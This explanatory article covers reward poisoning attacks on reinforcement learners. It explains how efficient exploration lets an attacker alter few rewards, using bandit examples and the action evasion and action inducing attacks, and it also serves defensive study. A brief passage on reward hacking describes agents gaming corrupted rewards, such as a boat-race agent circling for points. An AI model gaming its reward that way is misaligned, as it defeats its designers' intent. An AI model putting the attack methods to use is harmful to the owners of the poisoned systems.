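# Exploration as an attack surface: how corrupting a small share of training rewards misleads reinforcement learners

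## What are exploration and reward poisoning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earned high scores. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games and decide what a recommender system shows its users. In a reward poisoning attack, someone alters the scores during training, and the program learns behaviour that its owner did not want.

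Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) argued in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such an attacker needs to alter only a small fraction of the rewards. They reasoned that a competent learner soon stops trying actions that look bad, so an attacker who makes good actions look bad has little left to do. It is no surprise that false rewards can mislead a learner, since the rewards are all it has to go by. The claim that efficient exploration reduces the number of rewards an attacker must alter is much stronger, and it needs evidence.

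### The learner and its environment

The agent, or learner, is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. These terms are standard, and OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* explains them in more detail.

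Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward function, and the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a vertical corridor of five squares. The agent can move up or down from any of the three inner squares, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward counts for only 0.9 as much for each step it is delayed. The best policy is to move down from every inner square, which gives the lowest inner square a value of 1, the middle one 0.9 and the highest 0.81.

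A learner in the corridor can keep a table with one estimate for each square and move. A walking robot has far too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. Value-based methods such as deep Q-learning estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and favour the action with the highest estimate. Policy-based methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the policy directly. Several popular algorithms learn a policy and a Q function together: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3, and soft actor-critic (SAC).

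### Exploration against exploitation

An agent new to the corridor does not know that the bottom square gives a reward. It can exploit, which means taking the action that currently looks best, or explore, which means trying another action to learn its value. Exploring reduces the agent's reward now but may increase it later.

An agent that never explores can get permanently stuck on a mediocre action. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* describes how a few unlucky early samples can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The agent then always picks the mediocre action, and the best one stays "starved of data". A reward poisoner tries to cause the same failure deliberately.

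The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the worse-looking action on 5% of steps. Murphy points out that this share is the same whether the two estimated values are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. A fixed ε also wastes steps once the agent has learned which action is best, so practitioners often start with a high ε and lower it during training.

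When actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies to a joint, agents usually explore by adding noise, a small random shift, to their preferred action. DDPG and TD3 both work this way. The papers that introduced them do not mention changing the noise during training, according to *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), so this method has no settled equivalent of lowering ε.

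An entropy bonus rewards the policy for varying its actions. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the policy always picks the same action and greatest when it picks all actions equally often. The learner maximises its ordinary objective plus β times this quantity. *Count Counts* (2025) gives the resulting policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(A(s, a)/β), where the advantage A(s, a) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. This amounts to a graded form of epsilon-greedy, in which the agent often tries actions that are nearly as good as the best and hardly ever tries those that are much worse. In Murphy's example, which uses a rule of the same form with its temperature (the counterpart of β) set to 1, the agent takes the worse of two actions 45% of the time when their estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1, and practically never when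 they are 1 and 9.

An optimistic agent instead keeps a count N(a) of how often it has tried each action and picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the action's estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a version in which the bonus is a constant divided by the square root of N(a). A rarely tried action gets a large bonus, which makes the agent more likely to try it again, and the bonus shrinks with each try. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls methods like this directed, because they use what the agent has learned to decide where to explore, and calls exploration by blind random choice undirected. Much of the deep reinforcement learning that the attack papers target uses undirected exploration.

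### The attack and its limits

In reward poisoning, the agent is in state sₜ at step t and takes action aₜ, and the environment produces a reward rₜ. The attacker sees all three before the reward reaches the agent, and adds a number Δₜ of his choosing to it. The agent receives rₜ + Δₜ and learns from that. The attacker does not directly change the states, the actions or how the environment moves from one state to the next.

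Suppose every episode in the corridor starts in the middle square, and the attacker subtracts 0.5 whenever the agent moves down. Walking down to the goal now earns −0.5 on the first step and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the second, for a discounted total of −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05. Walking up earns 0, so the best policy from the middle square is now to go up, although each change is only half the reward for reaching the goal. Once the agent has learned to go up, it meets a false reward only when it tries moving down again.

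Xu and colleagues limit the attacker in several ways. C is the number of steps on which he alters the reward, and C/T is the corruption rate, where T is the total number of training steps. They treat the corruption rate as usually the most important limit and set it between 0.5% and 20% in their experiments. B, the per-step corruption, is the largest change he makes to any single reward (0.5 in the corridor). E caps the sum of the absolute changes within one episode. Their theorems omit E for simplicity, but in their experiments the attacker must leave a reward unchanged if altering it would break the cap on C or E.

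In practice, B and E depend on the task. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest expected total reward of any policy in an episode, and L_max the maximum episode length. Xu and colleagues keep E below V_max − V_min, so that the changes in an episode never exceed the gap between the best and the worst policy. But they set B above (V_max − V_min)/L_max, the range of the average reward per step, because smaller changes may have no effect on learning. The false rewards are therefore few, but each can be large compared with an ordinary one, so defences that clip or screen rewards have some chance of working.

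*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), a follow-up paper by two of the same researchers, uses C for the total size of all the changes. A hundred changes of 0.1 have the same total size as one change of 10, but they alter a hundred times as many steps. Below, C always means the number of altered steps.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can plan against both, while a black-box attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. The black-box attacker in Xu and colleagues' work knows which states and actions are possible but lacks the memory or computing power to learn much from what he observes, so he has to apply a simple rule at each step. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker with more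 resources who starts with no information, steers the learners into gathering data about the environment for him, and then attacks with an attack cost not much above that of the best white-box attack.

A black-box attacker still has a great deal of access, though the term can make him sound weaker than he is. He sees every state, action and reward during training, and can change any reward before the learner receives it.

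The attacker's goal may be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, he wants the learner to end up with any poor policy. Xu and colleagues judge success by the best policy the agent reaches at any point in training, scored on the true rewards. This is a hard test for the attacker, because a single good policy along the way counts against him. In a targeted attack, he wants the learner to adopt a particular policy. Xu and Singh judge this by how closely the agent's actions during training match the target policy's. For discrete actions, they use the share of steps on which the two differ. For continuous actions, they use the average distance between the two, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. They add that a target policy can score well by the owner's measure and still do something unsafe, which would make it harder to notice.

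Xu and colleagues suggest that someone could tamper with rewards in systems that take them from people. A recommender that learns from clicks or ratings gets its rewards from users, and a malicious user can supply false ones. The same is true of a robot that learns from human judgements. A simulator from an untrusted third party would be another weak point, since its code computes the reward. These routes are plausible, but their experiments use simulated control tasks, and the routes match the formal attacker only loosely. An ordinary user of a recommender rates only his own sessions. To tamper with the rewards for the learner's choices in any session, he would need many accounts or access to the pipeline that collects the ratings.

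### Neighbouring attacks and honest mistakes

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Some attacks combine these targets. For instance, the black-box attacker in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li and Zhang, 2024) can alter the state transitions as well as the rewards, which makes this attacker stronger than the reward poisoner defined above.

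The most closely related attack is perturbing observations, where the attacker changes what the agent sees, such as a few pixels of a camera image. This works because small changes to the input can cause large errors in a neural network's output. Xu and Singh note that their attack exploits the exploration strategy instead of the network. A learner without a neural network, such as the one that uses a table for the corridor, is therefore still vulnerable.

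Other attacks come after training, when the policy is fixed and the attacker looks for inputs on which it behaves badly. Exploration plays no part in these attacks because the agent has stopped learning. It also plays no part in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying actions itself. Attackers can poison the rewards in such data too, as *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, but if corrupting a small share of them is enough, the agent's exploration cannot be the reason.

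In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as a certain sticker on a road sign, and only then misbehaves. A backdoor is defined by this learned behavior, and the attacker may well use false rewards to plant it. The attacks of Xu and colleagues have no trigger, and the policies they produce perform poorly all the time.

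Rewards can also be wrong without an attacker. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes how an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another example is a hypothetical house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum, so the robot stays there. When the designer's reward function allows this kind of behavior, researchers call it reward hacking.

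The mathematics is much the same, since in both cases the agent trains on observed rewards that differ from the true ones. But the cases differ in how often the agent encounters the false rewards. In the boat race and the shower, the error is a bonus, so the agent collects it again and again. The poisoner in the corridor uses a penalty, which drives the agent away from the actions whose rewards are false, and the agent rarely tries them again.

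One negative result about mistaken rewards also applies to rewards that are falsified deliberately. If two environments differ only in their true rewards and the agent observes the same rewards in both, it cannot tell them apart. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses this to prove that, with no restriction on which rewards may be false or by how much, every policy's worst-case regret (its shortfall in true reward against the best policy) is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. Learning well from suspect rewards therefore requires a further assumption, such as a cap on how many are false, or another source of information about the true rewards.

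## Why does efficient exploration make a learner predictable to an attacker?

A cap on the number of false rewards protects a learner only if the attacker needs more of them than the cap allows. The argument that a few false rewards are enough to mislead an efficient explorer is easiest to follow in a bandit, an environment with a single state. The learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, each of which gives a random reward. Researchers call the actions arms, after the levers of slot machines, and each choice a pull.

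### A two-armed example

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. An attacker wants the learner to prefer B. Whenever the learner pulls A and gets a 1, the attacker changes it to a 0 with probability 2/3, so A appears to give a 1 with probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. He leaves B's rewards unchanged.

The learner uses UCB1, a standard optimistic rule. At step t it pulls the arm with the highest value of

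average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of times it has pulled that arm. Because ln t keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected arm creeps upwards, and the learner never abandons an arm completely.

In any bandit with fixed payoff probabilities, UCB1 pulls a worse arm on average at most 8 ln T / g² plus about 4.3 times in T steps, where g is the gap between that arm's average payoff and the best arm's. In the poisoned bandit, A is the worse arm and the gap is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Over a million steps, ln T is about 13.8, so the bound is about 2,770 pulls of A, or under 0.3% of the steps. The attacker alters 60% of the payoffs from those pulls, which is at most about 1,660 on average. The learner spends the rest of the run on B, earning 0.5 a step when it could have earned 0.9.

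The learner sees only rewards, and the poisoned rewards look exactly like those from a real bandit in which arm A yields 0.3. UCB1's guarantee holds in every fixed bandit, including this one. B is the best arm in that bandit, so the learner almost always pulls B, whose rewards the attacker doesn't alter.

Other learners visit A far more often over the same million steps:

| Learner | Pulls of A under attack | Share of steps |
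|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | at most about 2,770 | under 0.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed ε = 0.1 | about 50,000 | about 5% |
| Uniform random choice | about 500,000 | 50% |

The difference grows with the length of training. Over ten million steps, the UCB1 bound rises to about 3,230 pulls, or 0.03% of steps, while the fixed epsilon-greedy learner still visits A on 5% of them. In a run of only 10,000 steps, the UCB1 bound is about 1,850 pulls, or 18%. Training must therefore be long for the attack to need only a small share of the rewards.

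The attacker also needs to make A look clearly worse. If he made A appear to pay 0.4, the gap would be 0.1 and the bound would quadruple to about 11,060 pulls. If A appeared to pay 0.49, the bound would exceed a million pulls and be useless to him. If he turned every payoff from A into a 0, the bound would fall to about 450. Making A look worse means falsifying a larger share of its payoffs, but the learner pulls A so much less often that the attacker falsifies fewer payoffs in total.

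The attacker needs to alter few rewards because he lowers A's instead of raising B's. If he turned all of B's zeros into ones, the learner would still settle on B, but it would keep choosing the arm he was corrupting, so he would have to alter about half of B's roughly 989,000 rewards.

Unlike a learner stuck on B for lack of data, UCB1 keeps returning to A, but it receives more false evidence each time. The attacker has to keep falsifying A's rewards for as long as training lasts. If he stopped after a million steps, the next visits to A would yield an average reward of 0.9. That would raise A's average faster than the extra pulls would shrink its bonus, and the learner would gradually return to A.

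*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) discusses active arm elimination, a rule that tries all the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can get the best arm dropped by corrupting on the order of log T early steps, where T is the total number of steps. The learner never tries that arm again, so it can't recover even if every later reward is uncorrupted.

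### What the bandit attacks cost

The example assumes that the attacker knows both arms' true rewards, which he rarely would. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that the attacker doesn't need this knowledge. Their attacker sees each pull and its reward, and wants the learner to favour a target arm. The paper measures the total size of his changes to the rewards, whereas the example counted how many rewards he altered.

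An attacker who knows the average payoffs can subtract just enough from each non-target arm's reward, whenever the learner pulls it, to put that arm slightly below the target. If the learner's regret grows no faster than log T on honest rewards, this attack works with a total change to the rewards of order log T. A cruder attack subtracts the same constant from every non-target arm. It succeeds if and only if the constant exceeds the largest gap between the target and any better arm. An attacker who doesn't know the gaps can still succeed by picking a large enough constant, but he may then change the rewards more than necessary.

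In the paper's main attacks, the attacker estimates the arms' average rewards as it goes. Against epsilon-greedy, it lowers the rewards of each non-target arm until that arm's running average is below the target's by a safety margin, which shrinks as evidence about the target accumulates. The learner then picks the target whenever it exploits and pulls the other arms only when it explores at random. With K arms and exploration probability εₜ at step t, it pulls each non-target arm about (Σ εₜ)/K times over T steps. If εₜ falls in proportion to 1/t, the sum grows as log T, and so does the total corruption. If ε is fixed, the count is εT/K, a constant share of all steps. For two arms and ε = 0.1, this share is the 5% in the table.

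The simulations agree with the formula. Jun and colleagues ran a two-armed bandit with εₜ = 1/t for 10,000 rounds. The learner pulled the worse arm 6 times without the attack and 9,994 times under attack, when it pulled the better arm only six times. The expected number of random pulls is the sum of 1/t, about 9.8 over 10,000 rounds, so about five should go to the better arm. Against a version of UCB, the attacker got the learner to pull the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds.

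The attacker gets the number down to two by making very large changes at the start, which lower the better arm's average so far that the learner is unlikely to try it again for a long time. The paper puts no upper limit on the size of a change. If the attacker knows the training length T in advance, he can reduce the total amount by which he changes rewards to order √(log T), and the number of rewards he alters then stops growing with T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later achieved √(log T) without that advance knowledge.

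Limits on the rewards change this result. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves that when honest rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attacker can make UCB lose heavily with total changes that grow more slowly than log T. This is presumably compatible with the √(log T) attacks because those rely on changes of unlimited size. The same paper gives an attack that needs only order log T altered rewards against any learner whose regret on honest rewards is of order log T.

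Jun and colleagues built each of their attacks for a particular algorithm. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, introduced a more general attack. Their attacker keeps his own averages of the true rewards and changes a reward only when the learner pulls a non-target arm. He then subtracts the estimated gap between that arm and the target, plus an allowance for the uncertainty in his estimates. They proved that, with high probability, this works against any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret while changing rewards by a total of order log T, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of these algorithms the learner uses.

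Liu and Shroff also simulated attacks on UCB, epsilon-greedy with ε = 1/t, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Misleading UCB took the most corruption. They attribute this to UCB's continued exploration, since the other two settled quickly on the arm that the attacker had made look best. Their general attack, which works without knowing the learner's algorithm, needed much more corruption against UCB than the attack that Jun and colleagues had designed for it.

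These results follow from the learner's performance guarantee, which also limits how many rewards the attacker must alter. Let R be the learner's maximum regret, meaning the most expected reward it can lose over T steps in any fixed bandit with rewards in a given range. In the poisoned bandit, each pull of A appears to lose g, so the learner can pull A at most R/g times on average. The attacker alters rewards only on those pulls. For a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step goes to zero as training lengthens, the share of steps the attacker must corrupt also goes to zero.

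An attacker who poisons rewards only has to predict where the learner will settle and roughly how often it will try something else. He doesn't need to foresee individual choices, because he sees each action before changing its reward. Random choices therefore give the learner little protection, as the attacks on epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling show. Predicting individual choices matters in the setting Lykouris and colleagues study, where the adversary must prepare his changes before the learner picks an arm. They point out that rules like UCB are deterministic, so an adversary who knows the history can work out the next pull.

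### From one state to many

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms must handle many states, and they lack the kind of guarantee that UCB1 has. Xu, Zeng and Singh extended the argument to these algorithms by assuming that they have a similar guarantee.

In the May 2022 first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that their key insight was that state-of-the-art algorithms "strategically explore the environment to find a high-performing policy". For simplicity, they assumed that a learner in a fixed environment always finds the optimal policy and spends few rounds on states and actions of little value.

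The published version relaxes both assumptions and joins them into one, with three small numbers ε, δ and p. (This ε has nothing to do with the exploration rate in epsilon-greedy.) Xu and colleagues assume that when an efficient learner trains for T steps in a fixed environment, both of the following hold with probability at least 1 − p:

- The best policy it learns has a value within ε of the optimal policy's.
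- Its actions are on average within distance δ of the optimal ones, or (1/T) Σ d(aₜ, π*(sₜ)) ≤ δ.

Here π* is the optimal policy, and d is the distance between two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. With discrete actions, δ limits the share of steps on which the learner departs from the optimal policy.

The attacker then picks a false reward function and, throughout training, gives the learner the false reward for whatever action a it takes in state s. Xu and colleagues call the result an adversarial MDP. It has the true states, actions, transitions and starting distribution, but the attacker's rewards. The corridor in which every downward move loses 0.5 is a small example. The attacker can build an adversarial MDP without knowing the true reward function by adding a fixed penalty to whatever reward the environment produces.

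The false environment has to be fixed because the assumption covers only fixed environments. If the false rewards changed over time, the attacker would need to know how the learner's particular algorithm responds to change. When they depend only on the current state and action, the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can therefore expect an efficient algorithm to end up near the optimal policy of the false environment, whether it uses a Q function or adjusts its policy directly.

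The attacker's prediction is less precise than in the bandit. He doesn't know the transitions, so he usually can't work out which policy is best under the corrupted rewards. But if the penalty outweighs anything the penalised actions could gain, he knows that every near-optimal policy under those rewards avoids those actions. How badly such a policy performs on the true rewards depends on the environment and on which actions he penalised.

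Xu and colleagues draw two design principles from this. Near-optimal policies in the false environment should perform badly in the true one, and the two reward functions should agree on the actions that the false environment's optimal policy takes, or on actions close to them. The second principle keeps the total corruption small, because the learner takes those actions most of the time and the attacker does not change their rewards.

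For discrete actions, the expected number of corrupted steps is then at most

(1 − p)δT + pT.

The first term covers the runs in which the learner behaves as assumed and strays on at most δT steps. The second covers the remaining runs, in which the attacker might have to alter every reward. With δ = 0.03 and p = 0.01, for example, the bound is just under 4% of steps, and a quarter of that comes from the 1% of runs in which the assumption fails. An algorithm that occasionally fails to learn can therefore considerably increase the average number of rewards the attacker has to alter.

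With continuous actions, a learner that adds noise to every action almost never takes exactly the optimal one, so an attacker who penalised even the slightest deviation would have to alter nearly every reward. Xu and colleagues instead have the attacker tolerate deviations up to some margin. If the learner's actions are on average 0.05 away from the optimum and the attacker penalises only those at least 0.3 away, the learner can take penalised actions on at most 0.05/0.3, or about 17%, of steps. This bound is looser than in the discrete case, but a learner with small, regular noise might hardly ever stray that far.

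In their later work on targeted attacks, Xu and Singh kept only the part of the assumption that concerns actions. The attacker makes the target policy optimal in the false environment by imposing a penalty of at most Δ, which shrinks to zero as the learner's action approaches the target's. The average distance between the learner's actions and the target's is then at most δ + p, and the attacker's changes total at most (δ + p)TΔ. Both bounds depend on δ and p, which are small.

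Researchers have proved guarantees similar to this assumption for some algorithms in small environments, where the learner can keep a table. For deep reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because the algorithms are meant to find good policies and have to balance exploration against exploitation. They say that both epsilon-greedy exploration and action noise satisfy it. This is plausible if the concern is only how often the learner takes odd actions, although a fixed ε of 0.1 with four actions still produces a non-preferred action on 7.5% of steps, which is low but not negligible. However, a learner's preferred action isn't necessarily the optimal one, even if the learner usually takes it.

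The assumption also has to hold in the poisoned environment, which may be harder to learn than the original. The first paper applies it to any fixed environment. Xu and Singh apply it only to a "feasible" set of environments and separately assume that their attack produces one of these, which an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't check in advance. Xu and Singh also treat the success of their attack as indirect support for the assumption, while Xu and colleagues suggest that it may not hold in some cases where their own attacks did poorly. Testing the assumption therefore requires measuring how often the learner takes the penalised actions, not just how often the attack succeeds.

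### Being misled and being misled cheaply

The efficient-learner assumption combines two properties. The learner finds a near-optimal policy for whatever rewards it receives, so false rewards can mislead it. It also rarely deviates from near-optimal behavior while learning, so an attacker needs to corrupt only a small share of the rewards. One can test this argument on a learner that has only one of these properties.

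The first example is a learner that pulls A and B equally often for the whole million steps and then recommends the arm with the higher average payoff. Without an attack, it reliably finds the better arm, but it wastes half its pulls on the worse one. If an attacker makes A appear to pay 0.3 throughout, the learner almost certainly recommends B. The attacker has to alter about 300,000 payoffs to do this, about 180 times the limit for UCB1. The extra exploration still doesn't bring the learner closer to the truth, because the average of A's half a million reported payoffs is still about 0.3.

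This learner's exploration also lowers its earnings when nobody attacks it. It earns 0.7 a step on average where A would earn 0.9, a loss of 200,000 over the run. UCB1 loses at most about 280 when payoffs are uncorrupted, so an engineer who expects no attack has good reason to prefer it.

A purely greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average. It explores even less than UCB1 and takes even less corruption to mislead. If A's first payoff is a false 0 and B's first payoff is a 1, the learner never pulls A again. But it isn't efficient in the sense of the assumption, since it makes the same mistake in about 5% of runs (0.1 × 0.5) on uncorrupted payoffs. So low exploration is enough to make a learner easy to attack, whether or not it performs well. The argument about efficiency is more troubling because it applies to the learners that do perform well.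 A learner can't perform nearly optimally in every fixed environment if it spends a large share of its steps checking actions that look clearly bad.

Wasteful exploration does help in one situation, when the attacker can alter only a limited number of payoffs. Suppose he can alter at most 20,000, or 2% of the steps. That is more than enough to mislead UCB1. Against the learner that pulls both arms equally often, it lowers A's average only from 0.9 to 0.86, and the learner correctly recommends A. He would need to alter at least 200,000 payoffs just to bring A level with B, because the extra exploration supplies enough unaltered samples of A to outweigh the altered ones. A learner can also do its extra exploration more selectively, for instance by enlarging the bonus for uncertain actions.

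This trade-off between efficiency and robustness extends beyond the example. Lykouris and colleagues proved that a learner with logarithmic regret on uncorrupted rewards must, on some corrupted bandits, suffer a loss of the same order as the total corruption. This holds even though their adversary changes the rewards without seeing which arm the learner has drawn.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found a sharper threshold in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Their learner chooses each round from a new set of options, and each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. On honest rewards, the best achievable regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. They proved that if a learner comes close to this without knowing how much corruption to expect, total corruption of about the same order is enough to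 make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

He and colleagues add that the result doesn't rule out robustness for a less efficient learner, such as one whose regret on honest rewards grows as the number of rounds to the power 0.75. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, its regret would be about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for the efficient learner. The less efficient learner might withstand more corruption, but it would risk the larger loss even when nobody attacks.

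## How do the published attacks steer a deep reinforcement learner?

An attacker who expects the learner to settle on the best policy of a fixed false environment still has to choose the false rewards. In the first version of their paper, Xu and colleagues explained why he can't expect to find the ones that do the most damage for a given number of alterations. The best alteration at each step may depend on everything that has happened in training so far, so the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the length of training. He could treat the attack as a reinforcement learning problem, but its state would have to include every parameter of the learner's neural network. He would therefore need full knowledge of the learner, and his learning problem would be harder than the learner's.

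An earlier attack by Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) relies on the learner's own update rule. Xu and colleagues object that this attack requires knowing the learner's algorithm, works only against algorithms that learn from data gathered by their current policy, and takes more computing power than the learner uses. Their own attacks follow fixed rules. At each step, the attacker compares the learner's action with what a stored policy would do in the current state, then either subtracts a penalty from the reward or leaves it alone.

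### Altering rewards at random

The simplest attack is the uniform random attack, which Xu and colleagues use as a baseline. It needs no stored policy. The attacker alters each reward with a fixed probability κ, regardless of the state and action, and always adds the same amount Δ, which can be positive or negative. This shifts each reward by κΔ on average, so a policy's value changes by κΔ times its average episode length. The attack can therefore change the ranking of two policies only if their average episode lengths differ.

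Xu and colleagues prove that the attack fails in two cases. The first is when all episodes are equally long. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The second is when the attacker chooses the wrong sign. A bonus makes better policies look even better if their episodes are longer, and a penalty does the same if their episodes are shorter.

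Even with the right sign, the attack requires altering a large share of the rewards. In MountainCar, a standard test task, a car loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top of a hill or 200 steps have passed. To make the learner prefer staying in the valley, the attacker has to make the average reward per step positive. With bonuses of 2.5, the size Xu and colleagues allow in this task, that would mean altering more than 40% of the rewards. If the attacker alters only 2%, the learner loses an average of 0.95 points per step instead of 1, and still does best by reaching the top quickly.

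The attack wastes its budget because it spreads the alterations over every action in every state. To lower one action's average reward by the full 2.5, the attacker would have to alter every reward in training. An attacker who penalises only that action achieves the same reduction but alters a reward only when the learner tries that action.

An attack that alters few rewards does not necessarily harm the learner. If an attacker penalised an action that no good policy uses, very few rewards would change, but the learner would perform just as well. Reversing the sign of every reward misleads the learner badly, because the best policy under the reversed rewards is the worst under the true ones. But the learner then settles on actions whose rewards are false, so the attacker has to keep altering them until training ends. Xu and colleagues looked for rules that satisfy both of their design principles: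 the false rewards should mislead the learner badly, and the actions it settles on should receive their true rewards.

### Action evasion and action inducing

Both of their attacks start from a reference policy π†, which picks one action in each state. The attacker also chooses a penalty Δ, written here as a positive number that he subtracts, and a radius r between 0 and 1. As before, d is the distance between two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rules are:

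- **Action evasion:** subtract Δ whenever d(a, π†(s)) < r, so that the learner avoids the reference policy's action and anything close to it.
- **Action inducing:** subtract Δ whenever d(a, π†(s)) ≥ r, so that the learner takes the reference policy's action or something close to it.

With discrete actions, two actions are either the same (distance 0) or different (distance 1), so the radius has no effect. With four actions, action evasion penalises one action in each state, and action inducing penalises three. With only two actions, such as left and right, the attacks are equivalent, because penalising left is the same as inducing right.

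With continuous actions, the attacker forbids more of the action space as the radius grows under action evasion, and less under action inducing. Xu and colleagues used radii between about 0.3 and 0.75. They warn that a radius close to 0 or 1 could make the false environment too hard for the learner, and the attacker could then no longer predict what the learner will do.

A black-box attacker doesn't know which actions are good, so he picks the reference policy at random. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues used the initial, untrained policy of a learning algorithm. They use two mazes to explain why a random choice can be enough.

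A maze with walls has crossroads where only one direction leads to the exit. An attacker using action evasion penalises one random direction in every square. If the route to the exit passes ten such crossroads, each with four directions, the attacker penalises the correct direction at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Once is enough, because a learner that avoids the correct direction at that crossroads never gets out.

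Action evasion does little in a maze without walls, because the learner can usually go around a forbidden move and reach the exit a few steps later. Action inducing works better. The attacker in effect draws a random arrow in every square and penalises any move that departs from it, and a learner that follows the arrows will hardly ever reach the exit. Xu and colleagues compare this to walking at random, but fixed arrows are worse for the learner. A random walker would eventually reach the exit, whereas a learner that follows the arrows back to a square it has already visited repeats the same loop for the rest of the episode.

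Action inducing would also work in the maze with walls, but it penalises more actions than action evasion does. Early in training, a learner that still picks among four directions at random is penalised on 75% of its steps under action inducing and on 25% under action evasion. An attacker with a small budget could therefore use up much of it on action inducing before the learner has settled on a policy. In the experiments, neither attack did more damage than the other in every task.

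An attacker who knows the environment can make action evasion more effective by using a skilled policy as the reference, because the attack then penalises the actions that a good policy needs. With action inducing, a skilled reference policy would defeat the purpose of an untargeted attack, because the attacker would be teaching the learner to perform well.

### How large the penalty must be

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, and let N(π) be the number of penalised actions it takes per episode on average. Under either attack, its value in the false environment is

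V(π) − Δ N(π).

A policy that never takes a penalised action keeps its true value, and π̂ denotes the best such policy. Under action inducing with discrete actions, π̂ must be the reference policy, so the attacker knows in advance what the learner will learn. Many policies avoid every penalty under action evasion, so the attacker can't be sure which one π̂ will be.

The penalty is large enough if

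V(π̂) − ε > V(π) − Δ N(π)

for every policy π that does take penalised actions. Every near-optimal policy of the false environment then avoids those actions completely.

The more often a good policy needs the penalised actions, the smaller Δ can be. Suppose the exit of the walled maze is worth 100, everything else is worth 0, and the only route crosses one penalised square. The learner incurs the penalty once, so Δ has to be above 100. If the route crosses ten penalised squares, a penalty just above 10 is enough. The general formula in the first version of the paper has the same form. If some poor policy avoids the penalties altogether, the attacker needs a Δ of at most V_max − V_min, the gap between the best and worst policies, divided by the smallest N(π) of any policy he wants to rule out. Xu and colleagues expect good policies to share certain behaviours, so a reference policy with those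 behaviours should give a large N and a small penalty.

The formula is more useful for understanding the attack than for planning it. A black-box attacker doesn't know the values or N(π), so he has to choose a large penalty and hope it is enough. As the maze example shows, the penalty needed can be very large if success depends on one rare action. A cap on the size of each alteration would protect such a task better than it would protect a task in which the learner needs the penalised action all the time.

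Taken strictly, the condition is also too demanding for large environments. A policy could match π̂ except in one state that it almost never reaches, where it takes a penalised action. Its expected penalty would be smaller than ε, so it would still count as near-optimal, whatever the size of Δ. Such a policy would add few alterations, but the theorem describes an idealised case in a continuous environment.

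### What the theorems guarantee

When the condition holds and the learner is efficient, Xu and colleagues prove two bounds for both attacks. The expected performance of the learned policy, scored on the true rewards, is at most

(1 − p) V(π̂) + p V*,

where V* is the value of the truly optimal policy and p is the probability that the learner doesn't behave as assumed. The performance bound holds because a learner that avoids the penalised actions can do no better than π̂. The other bound is the one given earlier for discrete actions, an expected (1 − p)δT + pT altered steps at most.

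The proof does not guarantee that V(π̂) is low. In the maze without walls, action evasion satisfies every condition of the theorem, but the learner still finds the exit.

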